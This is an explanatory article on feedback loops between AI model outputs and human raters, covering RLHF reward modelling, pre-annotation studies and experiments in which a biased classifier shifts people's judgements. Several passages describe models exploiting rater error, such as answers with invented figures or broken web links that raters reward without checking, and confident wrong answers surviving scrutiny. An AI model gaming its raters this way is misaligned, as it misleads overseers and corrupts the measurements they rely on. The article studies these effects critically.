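# Feedback Loops Between AI Model Outputs and Human Raters

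## How raters train a model, and how the model can change the raters

Companies that build AI chatbots rely on human judgement to train and test their models. A rater is anyone whose judgement of a model's output is recorded for these purposes, whether an annotator paid to compare answers, a volunteer who votes on a comparison site for the better of two models, or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button.

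Raters read what models write, sometimes for hours a day, and this can change how they judge it. Someone who has compared a thousand chatbot answers may come to expect headings and bullet points, or may become harder to please. If these changed judgements are then used to train or score the next model, the result is a rater feedback loop. The loop matters mostly for measurement, because a rising score may mean that the model got better or that its raters got used to it.

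### From a vote to a number

The basic record is the preference label, which records which of two outputs a rater preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered its early labels. A crowdworker typed a request into a chat window, saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. At first, some 20 people produced about 80% of the data. When the researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

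Raters record their preferences through different interfaces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes five- and eight-step scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", thumbs up and down, and votes between paired answers on Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. Training usually uses only which answer was preferred, not how strongly.

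Nobody can ask a person about every output that a model produces during training. Engineers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' votes. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the numbers for two answers into the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

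If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance is 73% if the first response's reward is 1 higher and 88% if it is 2 higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the predictions, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

To fit the reward model, engineers take each label, compute the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice, and adjust the model to make the negative logarithm of that probability small on average. A confident wrong prediction raises this average much more than an uncertain wrong one. The procedure doesn't take into account why the rater made her choice, so the model can learn to reward whatever swayed her, whether accuracy, length, flattery or a web link that looks real.

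### From the number to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those numbers to change the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. On its own, this would push the chatbot towards any odd behavior that happens to score well, so engineers also penalize it for moving away from the starting model.

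Write p0(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an output y, and p(y) for the probability after training. RLHF tries to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over outputs drawn from p:

r(y) − k · log(p(y) / p0(y))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient k sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

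The best possible p has an exact form, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Divide the quantity by −k, and the task becomes to minimise the average of log(p(y) / (p0(y)·exp(r(y)/k))). The terms p0(y)·exp(r(y)/k) do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum, Z, to get a proper distribution. What is left is the divergence between p and that distribution, minus log Z, which training cannot affect. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. Hence the optimum:

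p*(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/k) / Z

Suppose the starting model writes plain and bulleted summaries equally often, and raters prefer the bulleted one in 55 comparisons out of 100. The gap in reward is then log(55/45), or about 0.2. With k = 1, the optimal model writes bullets 55% of the time, matching the raters' preference rate, but with k = 0.1 it writes them 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model, and the raters then read mostly bulleted summaries. Real training only approaches this optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

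A weak penalty also lets the model drift toward outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores become unreliable. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Meta, which developed seven versions of a social chatbot internally and then released eight more on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's answers higher than the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure, but in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team afterwards treated any figure above 65% as a warning.

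### Why labelling comes in rounds

Companies also keep buying labels because of that unreliability. Each round of training produces a chatbot that writes differently, and the old labels are little help in judging the new writing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already recommended collecting labels throughout training, with the reward model retrained 19 times. Fresh labels mattered for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers new models roughly every week for about five weeks. Under a typical contract today, according to Lambert, labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks.

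Figures from Meta show how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. Nie and colleagues trained one on labels up to September 2024. It predicted annotators' choices in finished conversations with 72.5% accuracy on the September batch, but only 56 to 58% on the October, November and December batches. Where annotators chatted live with the model, the reward model's accuracy on the later batches was 50 to 51%, about the same as guessing. Adding the new labels restored most of the lost accuracy. A reward model trained on everything up to December reached 74.2% on December's finished conversations, compared with 61.9% for its predecessor.

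That decay does not prove that the annotators' tastes changed, because the chatbot's outputs also changed between batches, and that alone would be expected to make the predictions stale. The December reward model also predicted the September labels slightly better than the September one had, so the old and new votes do not flatly contradict each other. This is only weak evidence that tastes held steady, since a large reward model could learn one set of tastes for old-looking answers and another for new-looking ones. Nie and colleagues say that each batch seems to capture rather distinct preferences.

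*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) formally describes the cycle, in which raters in round n compare pairs of responses generated by the model from round n − 1. Engineers can then train the reward model on only the newest labels or pool them with earlier ones, as Meta did. If raters' standards are changing, using only the newest labels tracks the change immediately, while pooling blends past and present standards into one that perhaps no rater ever held.

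### The same votes as a test

Human judgements also serve as ground truth, the labels that testers treat as correct when they score a model. AI judges now do a lot of routine scoring. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. But people still supply the reference labels for many tests, and if a company checks its AI judge against human votes, any change in how those people judge will affect the check.

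Anthropic's early work used the same human votes to test models and to train them. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once, counted how often each model won, and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. If the workers had come to prefer the style of Anthropic's models, the reward model would have learned that preference and the Elo scores would have confirmed it, so nothing in the setup would have revealed the problem.

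Whether training appears to work can depend on which labels are used to test the reward model. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of responses in a set. When they tested against the vote of one annotator picked at random, an untrained reward model scored 59.0% and the trained ones scored 58.9 to 60.2%, so training appeared nearly useless. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Single-annotator votes are so noisy that they can easily hide a shift of a few points in what raters want.

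### The four links

For a model to change the standard that people later apply to it, four things have to happen in order:

1. Exposure: the model's output reaches a rater.
2. Change: the rater's belief or standard shifts because of it.
3. Record: someone stores a judgement that the rater makes after the shift.
4. Reuse: that record trains or scores a later model.

Paid annotators read model outputs and record judgments of them as their job, and they are paid because those judgments are used in training. The only uncertain step in the feedback loop is whether the outputs change the annotators. For the general public, the uncertain step is whether they rate outputs at all. A person may well pick up an opinion or a turn of phrase from a chatbot but never rate anything, so the influence doesn't return to the model through ratings.

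Raters' preferences can also change because of fashion, fatigue or experience with rival products, and a record of votes over time will show drift whatever the cause. To attribute the drift to the model, a researcher needs to compare raters with similar people who did not see its output. Such evidence is scarce for professional annotators. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences among the field's open questions, and points out that reward modelling treats one person's many labels as independent. Theorists call predictions that alter what they predict "performative", and have worked out when repeated retraining on them stabilizes.

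### Four explanations for one shift in the votes

A hypothetical firm asks its raters to compare two summaries of the same news article, one a plain paragraph and the other a bulleted list. In January, the list gets 40% of the votes. By June, after the raters have spent five months working with a model that writes mostly in bullets, the list gets 60%.

The raters may have grown used to bullet points and now prefer summaries that use them, even when summaries without them are equally accurate and complete.

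Alternatively, the model's outputs may exploit rater error. The raters still want a faithful summary, but the newer bulleted lists contain precise-looking figures that appear nowhere in the article, and nobody has time to check them.

Another possibility is staff turnover. The firm replaced half its raters in March, and the newcomers already liked bullet points, so the pool's overall preference shifted without any individual rater changing their mind.

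Finally, the raters may value faithfulness as much as before but have become better at judging it. After months of practice, they may have noticed that the plain paragraphs tend to leave out the article's main caveat.

A reward model fitted to the June votes would learn to favour bullets in every one of these cases. Telling them apart takes extra work with the raters who were there in January:

| Explanation | They judge January's pairs again | They judge pairs with equally good content | They check June's pairs against the article |
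|---|---|---|---|
| Changed standard | More votes for bullets | More votes for bullets | Votes stand |
| Exploited error | Same as in January | Same as in January | Votes for bullets fall |
| Changed pool | Same as in January | Same as in January | Votes stand |
| Better-informed judgement | More votes for bullets | Same as in January | Votes stand |

Having raters judge January's pairs again applies the idea of an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels. In this example, it cannot show whether the raters' standard has changed or they have become better informed, and the two call for opposite responses. The January labels are a useful check on the June ones if the raters have merely got used to bullets. But if they have learned to spot missing caveats, the January labels are worse, and a firm that holds on to them preserves mistakes its raters have since learned to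 avoid.

Real records mix these explanations. Bai and colleagues found that the Elo gaps between their models had narrowed since an earlier experiment, which they put down mainly to a change in how the models generated text. They added that the mix of crowdworkers might have changed, or the workers' expectations, since by then most of them had been talking to better models. They could not tell from the data whether the pool of raters or the raters' standard had changed. The same crowdworkers' ratings also include a clear case of exploited error. The workers often preferred answers containing broken web links, presumably because they did not click them, even though their instructions said that lying is not helpful.

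Errors of this kind get harder to catch as models improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers a system whose confident but wrong answers survive human scrutiny, even though the system has the information needed to identify the errors. Part of the paper's remedy is to have AI help the people checking the answers make better-informed judgements. This may well work, but it also shows raters another model output just before they vote.

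## Annotators who see a model's suggested labels

In many labelling projects, a language model proposes labels for each item and a person reviews them, keeping what looks right and changing the rest. Researchers call this pre-annotation. It is older than chatbots, and its appeal is that checking a label should take less work than choosing one. Researchers can test whether the suggestions affect annotators' judgement by hiding them from some annotators and comparing the two groups' labels.

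In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers to study labeling with a model's suggestions. Their main material was 200 quotes from group conversations about the pandemic and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives influenced a health decision. An annotator read a quote and ticked every label that applied.

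The control group saw only the quote. A second group also saw the words "Suggested tags:" and a list of labels that GPT-4 had picked. A third group saw the same line worded as "Suggested tags from AI:", and a fourth saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the form. Five people in each group labelled every quote, and nobody was in more than one group. The researchers repeated the plain-text version twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and once with conversations from Boston.

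No expert had fixed the right answers, so the study built its ground truth by majority vote, as many projects do. A label counted for a quote if at least three of the five annotators ticked it. The researchers then asked what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the crowd had also given, and repeated the count with stricter thresholds:

| Annotators who had to agree | Crowd without suggestions | Crowds shown GPT-4's suggestions |
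|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the group with highlighted labels. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

The suggestions saved no time. Annotators in the New York control group averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw GPT-4's labels and 91 for those who saw Llama's. Some of the extra time may have gone to an added question about how useful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators did report understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. About 12% of answers to the hidden test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so as far as the researchers could tell, assisted annotators weren't simply clicking through.

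### A better score for an unchanged model

The study used F1 to score a model against the crowd's labels. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's labels that also appear in the ground truth) and recall (the share of the ground truth's labels that the model found).

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 lies closer to the lower of the two, so a model that tags everything gets perfect recall but still scores badly.

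One example is the label "Basing decisions on data", for speakers who weighed research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. The unassisted crowd gave it to 4 quotes. GPT-4 must have suggested it for about 18, including those 4, judging by the published scores. Its precision was 22% (4/18), its recall 100% and its F1 .36 when measured against the unassisted crowd's labels. The crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text gave the label to 19 quotes, about 15 of which GPT-4 had suggested. The same 18 suggestions therefore had a precision of 83%, a recall of 79% and an F1 of .81 against this crowd's labels.

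GPT-4's F1, averaged over all 20 labels, was .47 against the unassisted crowd and .79 against the crowd that had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from .44 to .79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions. Neither model had changed, so the entire gain came from the different human labels used to score them.

Evaluators could live with this if every score rose by a similar amount, since they could subtract it. But the size of the increase varied greatly from label to label:

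| Label | GPT-4's F1, unassisted crowd | GPT-4's F1, assisted crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | .81 | .81 |
| Mistrust or Skepticism | .65 | .94 |
| Unmet community needs | .45 | .55 |
| Trust, Rapport, & Relationships | .28 | .82 |
| Health Education & Support | .20 | .76 |

When scored against the unassisted labels, GPT-4 was good at spotting talk about life after the pandemic but poor at spotting talk about trust in community organisations. It was equally good at both when scored against the assisted labels. A team that used the assisted scores to decide which labels it could safely automate would have seen no sign of the problem with the trust label.

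Comparisons between models suffer too, as an experiment from before the era of chatbots makes clear. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, worked with parsers, programs that mark the grammatical structure of a sentence. Five MIT students with two months of training produced three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. One key came from people annotating from scratch, with a second person checking. The other two came from people correcting the output of a parser, Turbo in one case and RBG in the other. Measured by the share of words given both the right link and the right grammatical label, the results were:

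| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers score equally on the human key, and each scores higher than the other on the key made from its own output. Both also score higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human one, because parsers share some tendencies that people don't. Pre-annotating with a third party's model therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral test. The same may well be true of language models, since GPT-4's and Llama's labels had an F1 of .62 with each other, higher than either reached with the unassisted crowd.

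Researchers often draw conclusions directly from the labels, and here the suggestions changed those conclusions. "Basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for getting vaccinated. It appeared 19 times in the assisted labels, tying for second place with the wish to get back to normal. A health department that relied on the assisted count might spend money explaining trial results to people who had hardly mentioned them.

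This experiment contains all four links of the rater feedback loop in half an hour's work. The annotators saw the model's output, their answers shifted, and the researchers recorded those answers and used them to score the model that had made the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues added the last link as a demonstration. They note that nobody recommends testing a model on labels it has influenced, but they expect it to happen as more systems ask people merely to approve what a model has written. Their experiment leaves open whether the annotators' own standards changed, because nobody asked them to label another batch without help. They may have deferred to the suggestions without changing their own views.

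### Agreement without independence

Researchers usually check labels by measuring how often annotators agree. If five people read a quote separately and all choose the same label, something in the quote probably led them to it. That inference is sound only if they judge independently, and showing them all the same suggested label gives them another reason to agree.

If five annotators each accepted 80% of suggestions at random, without reading the quotes, at least three of them would endorse 94% of the suggestions, and all five would endorse 33%. The corresponding figures for the assisted crowds in the New York experiment were 81 to 87% and 28 to 38%. Those annotators did read the quotes, but a group that read nothing could have produced about as much agreement, so agreement alone cannot show that the labels are right.

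People have long mistaken the higher agreement between annotators who see suggested labels for higher quality. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated for grammar, became the standard test for parsers. In 1993, its developers found that annotators agreed on 92.8% of parts of speech when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. As Berzak and colleagues recount, the project concluded that starting from the program's output made the labels more consistent and better, and developers of German, French and Arabic treebanks adopted the method.

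Higher agreement can also remove useful information from the data. On questions such as whether a remark is hateful, people disagree for reasons worth knowing. If a suggested label leads five annotators to choose the same answer, the data won't show that disagreement.

### Perhaps the suggestions were right

However, an annotator facing 20 tick-boxes for every quote will miss some that apply, and a model's suggestions can catch them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project that shows annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own, reports one such case. The annotators had missed that "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggests a vegetarian speaker, but the model had caught it. If GPT-4's suggestions mostly corrected oversights like this, its true score was nearer to .79, and the unassisted crowd's labels had understated it.

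The New York experiment can't rule this out. Its unassisted annotators were untrained, and their agreement in a preliminary exercise was low to moderate, so their majority label is an unreliable standard. The community workers who wrote the list of labels had also applied it to quotes from the conversations. Their judgements might have served as an outside check, but the paper reports no comparison with them.

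In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check a suggested greenhouse gas emissions figure for each of ten tables from company reports. Experts had already established the correct figures. The researchers told the crowdworkers that an AI had extracted the suggested figures, but wrote the suggestions themselves to control which ones were wrong and how. They scored people on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

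Undercorrection is the share of a model's wrong suggestions that people accept, and overcorrection is the share of its right ones that they reject. Both depended heavily on the table. Participants accepted 18% of garbled numbers, about 23% of figures copied from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, and 69% of mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. One correct suggestion looked wrong to people who didn't know the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it. If the four scored errors included one of each type, undercorrection averaged about a third, and the overall accuracy of 66 to 68% implies about the same for overcorrection.

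Annotators most often missed errors they could catch only by applying a definition, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. For example, they had to decide whether a remark about the vaccine counted as "Basing decisions on data."

Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, which had no clear effect. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which is surprising if one expects people to learn quickly whether to trust a tool. Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%.

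Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than these conditions did. About 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who were sceptical of AI rejected more suggestions, both correct and incorrect, and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI missed more errors. Participants who had not taken the survey behaved like those who liked AI, which is a little worrying because an ordinary project would get annotators like them.

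More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favours sceptics, so it would be rash to conclude that firms should hire them. For example, a sceptic might accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast might accept 40% of wrong suggestions and reject 30% of right ones. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 68% of the time and the enthusiast 64%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right about 66% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. Which annotator does better depends on how accurate the model is, and a firm that is still evaluating the model doesn't know that yet.

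*Bias in the Loop* had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows how often people accepted the model's errors but not how often they would have made the same errors alone. An experiment that Megagon, an AI research lab, presented in 2024 had both a control group and known answers. Seeing the language model's label made annotators more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The net effect varied by task. People judging how two sentences relate in meaning did best when they saw the model's label with an explanation, but the model's help made no significant difference for people judging what position a text takes.

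The objection is partly right. Suggestions from a good model can improve the labels, and they may have improved some of those in New York. But they also make the evaluation less valid, because the model's score rises both when an annotator accepts a correct label she would have missed and when she accepts a wrong one. Evaluators cannot tell from the assisted labels how much of the increase was deserved.

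Berzak and colleagues checked this by having a student who had not worked on a given sentence compare its three answer keys wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. These judges preferred the human-made key to the parser-based ones in 57 to 64% of cases. Most of the damage came from labels that only one of the two parsers had proposed. Where a reviewer had approved such a label, the judges preferred the human version 74 to 85% of the time, compared with only 52 to 58% where both parsers had proposed the same label. In this case, at least, the corrected parser labels produced higher scores but were worse than the human-made ones. However, the judges were on the same team as the annotators and may have shared their habits.

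What the annotator sees also matters. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were true.

The company's AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical unassisted rater. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with those sentences. Raters shown the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence relied on it too much, and they did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found helped raters when it was right and did not reduce their accuracy when it was wrong.

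This supports the proposal by Shah and colleagues to have AI assist the people who check its answers, but only for some kinds of assistance and perhaps only for a while. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pointed towards an answer became harmful.

### Whether experts resist better

Crowdworkers paid $12 an hour, as in the New York study, have little reason to dispute a plausible suggested label. Schroeder and colleagues say that people who know the subject might behave differently, but they did not test any.

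*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested four experts in international policy, who assigned topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%. Those averages correspond to an F1 of about .50 unassisted and .75 assisted, very close to the crowdworkers' figures. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked much faster with help, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Four people and four interviews are a very small sample, and this study too lacked an independent standard of correctness.

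Radiologists have been a better test because researchers can compare their readings with an established diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

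Experience gave fuller protection against wrong AI suggestions in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, at least four weeks apart. When the AI marked a harmless vessel, the three least experienced radiologists confidently called it clear in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The three most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The AI also helped the least experienced radiologists find real aneurysms. They found 69% on their own and all of them with the AI.

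Trained annotators don't always converge on a tool's answers, either. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) asked five of them to revise a program's analysis of Brazilian television news. The program had labelled each word with the scene it calls to mind, such as buying or selling, a task that often allows more than one good answer. The annotators could accept, change or delete each suggestion and add labels of their own. Their revised labels were more varied than the ones people produced from scratch. The program did considerably worse than people when it worked alone, so the annotators had plenty to correct.

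*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a smaller result in the same direction. Two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70 to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, while the work took about 50% longer. But the annotators did the blind round second, after seeing how the model labelled emotions.

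## A laboratory loop between people and a biased classifier

An annotator who accepts a model's suggested label may only be deferring to the model, or she may have started to see the material as it does. To tell which, researchers need her judgement from before the model's answer appears. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, collected such judgements in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, a classifier learned from one group's judgements of faces, and a new group then worked alongside it.

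Each of the 50 people in the first group saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from an earlier study and ranged in 50 steps from a sad to a happy photograph of the same person, so the researchers knew the right answers. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants were right 63% of the time and answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Much of that slight bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when they answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time, compared with an average of 51.9% afterwards.

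Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image classifier, on the group's 5,000 answers. It labelled 65.3% of 300 new arrays "more sad", though again only half of them were. The same network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the extra bias came from training on people's answers.

Next, 50 new people judged 150 arrays on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more with the classifier. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the trials where the classifier disagreed. In a separate experiment, people with no partner changed only 4% of their answers.

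The first answers matter more because participants gave them before seeing the classifier's answer for that array. The share of "more sad" among them rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. By then, participants had adopted about three quarters of the classifier's bias.

The paper describes this as an amplification of the participants' own bias, which is slightly inaccurate. They showed a small bias at the start (52.2%), but it disappeared with practice before they interacted with the classifier. They then learned from the classifier an enlarged version of the first group's bias.

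### How 53% becomes 65%

Training pushes a classifier to match as many labels as possible. When people disagree about similar pictures, the classifier matches the most labels by always giving the more common answer. Suppose that people judge 100 arrays, of which 30 are hard to tell:

| Arrays | Number | People answer "more sad" | Classifier answers "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 35 | 90% | 100% |
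| Clearly happy | 35 | 10% | 0% |
| Hard to tell | 30 | 60% | 100% |
| All | 100 | 53% | 65% |

On the hard arrays, a classifier that always answers "more sad" matches 60% of the labels. If it copied people's 60:40 split at random, it would match only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so the strategy that matches more labels turns people's modest tendency into a fixed rule. These invented numbers reproduce the experiment's totals, but the real network did not behave this neatly and gave the correct answer for only 66% of the arrays.

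Glickman and Sharot checked that noise was responsible by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, each 53% "more sad". In one set, the labels were correct except for the 3% that the researchers had switched. The network trained on this set had a bias of 3 percentage points, the same as its labels. In the other set, the labels were random, so the arrays didn't help predict them and the best guess was always the more common label. The network trained on that set called every array "more sad".

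Preference labels are noisy too, as Anthropic's early data showed. But a reward model predicts the probability of each choice, so a well-fitted one reproduces a 60:40 split among raters. RLHF with a weak KL penalty can then exaggerate that split.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that how much classifiers amplify bias varied with the size of the model and the amount of training data, and that models trained on very small or very large datasets appeared to amplify it less. A forced choice between two answers doesn't explain every case of amplification. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o and other language models appeared more biased than people when judging competence from faces, and still did when they answered on a nine-point scale.

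### The same experiment with people in the middle

To test whether people would pick up a bias from anyone they worked with, Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with 50 people, who studied the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new ones alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 53.1%. Another 50 people then worked with these answers in place of the classifier's. The researchers also gave two more groups of 50 false information about their partner, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that they came from an AI.

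| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer when contradicted | Own first answers "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% rising to 61.4% |
| Classifier | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% rising to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% rising to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 51.5% on average, no significant rise |

The top and bottom rows support the paper's main claim that AI amplified bias and other people did not. But the classifier was also far more biased than the human partners, so those rows differ in the strength of the bias as well as its source. Comparing the top two rows is fairer because both groups saw the same classifier's answers. When participants believed the answers came from a person, they gave way roughly half as often and ended up at 55.3% instead of 61.4%. A group of human colleagues with a bias as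 strong and consistent as the classifier's might therefore have had some influence, though probably less than the AI did.

The label "AI" strongly affected whether people changed an answer on the spot. Its effect on what they learned was less clear. Statistically, the label made a detectable difference only to how the bias developed over the six blocks, whereas the source of the answers also affected the overall level of bias.

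Participants could reasonably treat the classifier as a slightly better judge than the people it learned from, since it was right 66% of the time and they were right 63% of the time. But participants had no easy way to learn from its accuracy without also absorbing its bias.

### Dots, an accurate AI and an image generator

In the second task, which had no initial human bias to amplify, 120 people watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They worked for 30 trials with each of three simple programs. One always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by 25 points on average, and the third made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the program's answer before seeing it, so they could not copy it.

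Working with the biased program raised the average bias in people's own estimates from 0.6 points to 2.7. With the other two programs, their average bias was between 1.1 and 1.3 points, not significantly different from the starting level. A separate group of 50 people worked only with the biased program for five blocks. Their bias averaged about 5 points over those blocks, a fifth of the program's, and rose by about a point per block. This fraction was smaller than in the face task, perhaps because people can see that an estimate 25 points too high is wrong.

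The accurate program made people better at the task, reducing their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Another group of 50 who worked only with this program improved by 3.6 points. The same mechanism can therefore spread skill as well as bias, so a rater whose judgements move towards a model's has not necessarily become a worse judge.

The biased program made people's estimates more lopsided but did not significantly change their average error, so a manager of raters who tracked only average error would have missed the shift. Participants also said that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence from both. Asking raters whether a model has changed their judgement may therefore reveal little.

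Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They asked it for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Then 100 people looked at sets of six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half next viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while the other half viewed abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the choosing task.

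After seeing the generated pictures, participants chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the control group, which saw fractals instead, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up experiment with small changes to the task gave the same result. But people who see 100 screens of financial managers before being asked to pick one out may well guess what the experiment is about, which is a clue the control group didn't have. The question also has no agreed correct answer, although the researchers argue from employment figures that White men were not the right default.

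### Where the laboratory loop stops

The face experiment completes most of the rater feedback loop. The researchers trained a model on people's judgements, showed its output to new people, and recorded how those people's own judgements shifted. But they did not train another model on the shifted judgements. The classifier stayed the same throughout the third stage, and in the other two tasks the researchers did not train any model on the participants' answers. The paper's "snowball effect" is therefore a prediction about what would happen if the process continued.

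The bias might not keep growing. Suppose the new participants in the example above came to call 90% of the hard arrays "more sad". They would give that answer 62% of the time overall, close to what the real participants reached. A classifier trained on their answers would still answer "more sad" 65% of the time, because it would call all the hard arrays sad, as the first classifier already did. Real arrays, however, vary gradually from sad to happy. If the participants' shift led them to call some mildly happy arrays sad more often than not, the second classifier would be more biased than the first.

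*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) retrained image classifiers over many rounds, with no people in between, on data that included the models' own labels. Bias grew in several experiments. It grew less when the first model was better calibrated, meaning that its predictions better matched the true frequencies. It shrank in some runs where calibration seems to have improved with more data.

In hiring experiments cited in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly. The paper argues that such decisions then flow back into the text and feedback companies use to train the next model. This is plausible, but the experiments show only the system's influence on people, though some accounts, including this one, treat the whole loop as established.

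### Whether the bias lasts

Glickman and Sharot left open whether the learned bias persists after people stop working with the AI. No other team appears to have repeated their face experiment exactly, but several have tested the same idea with other tasks.

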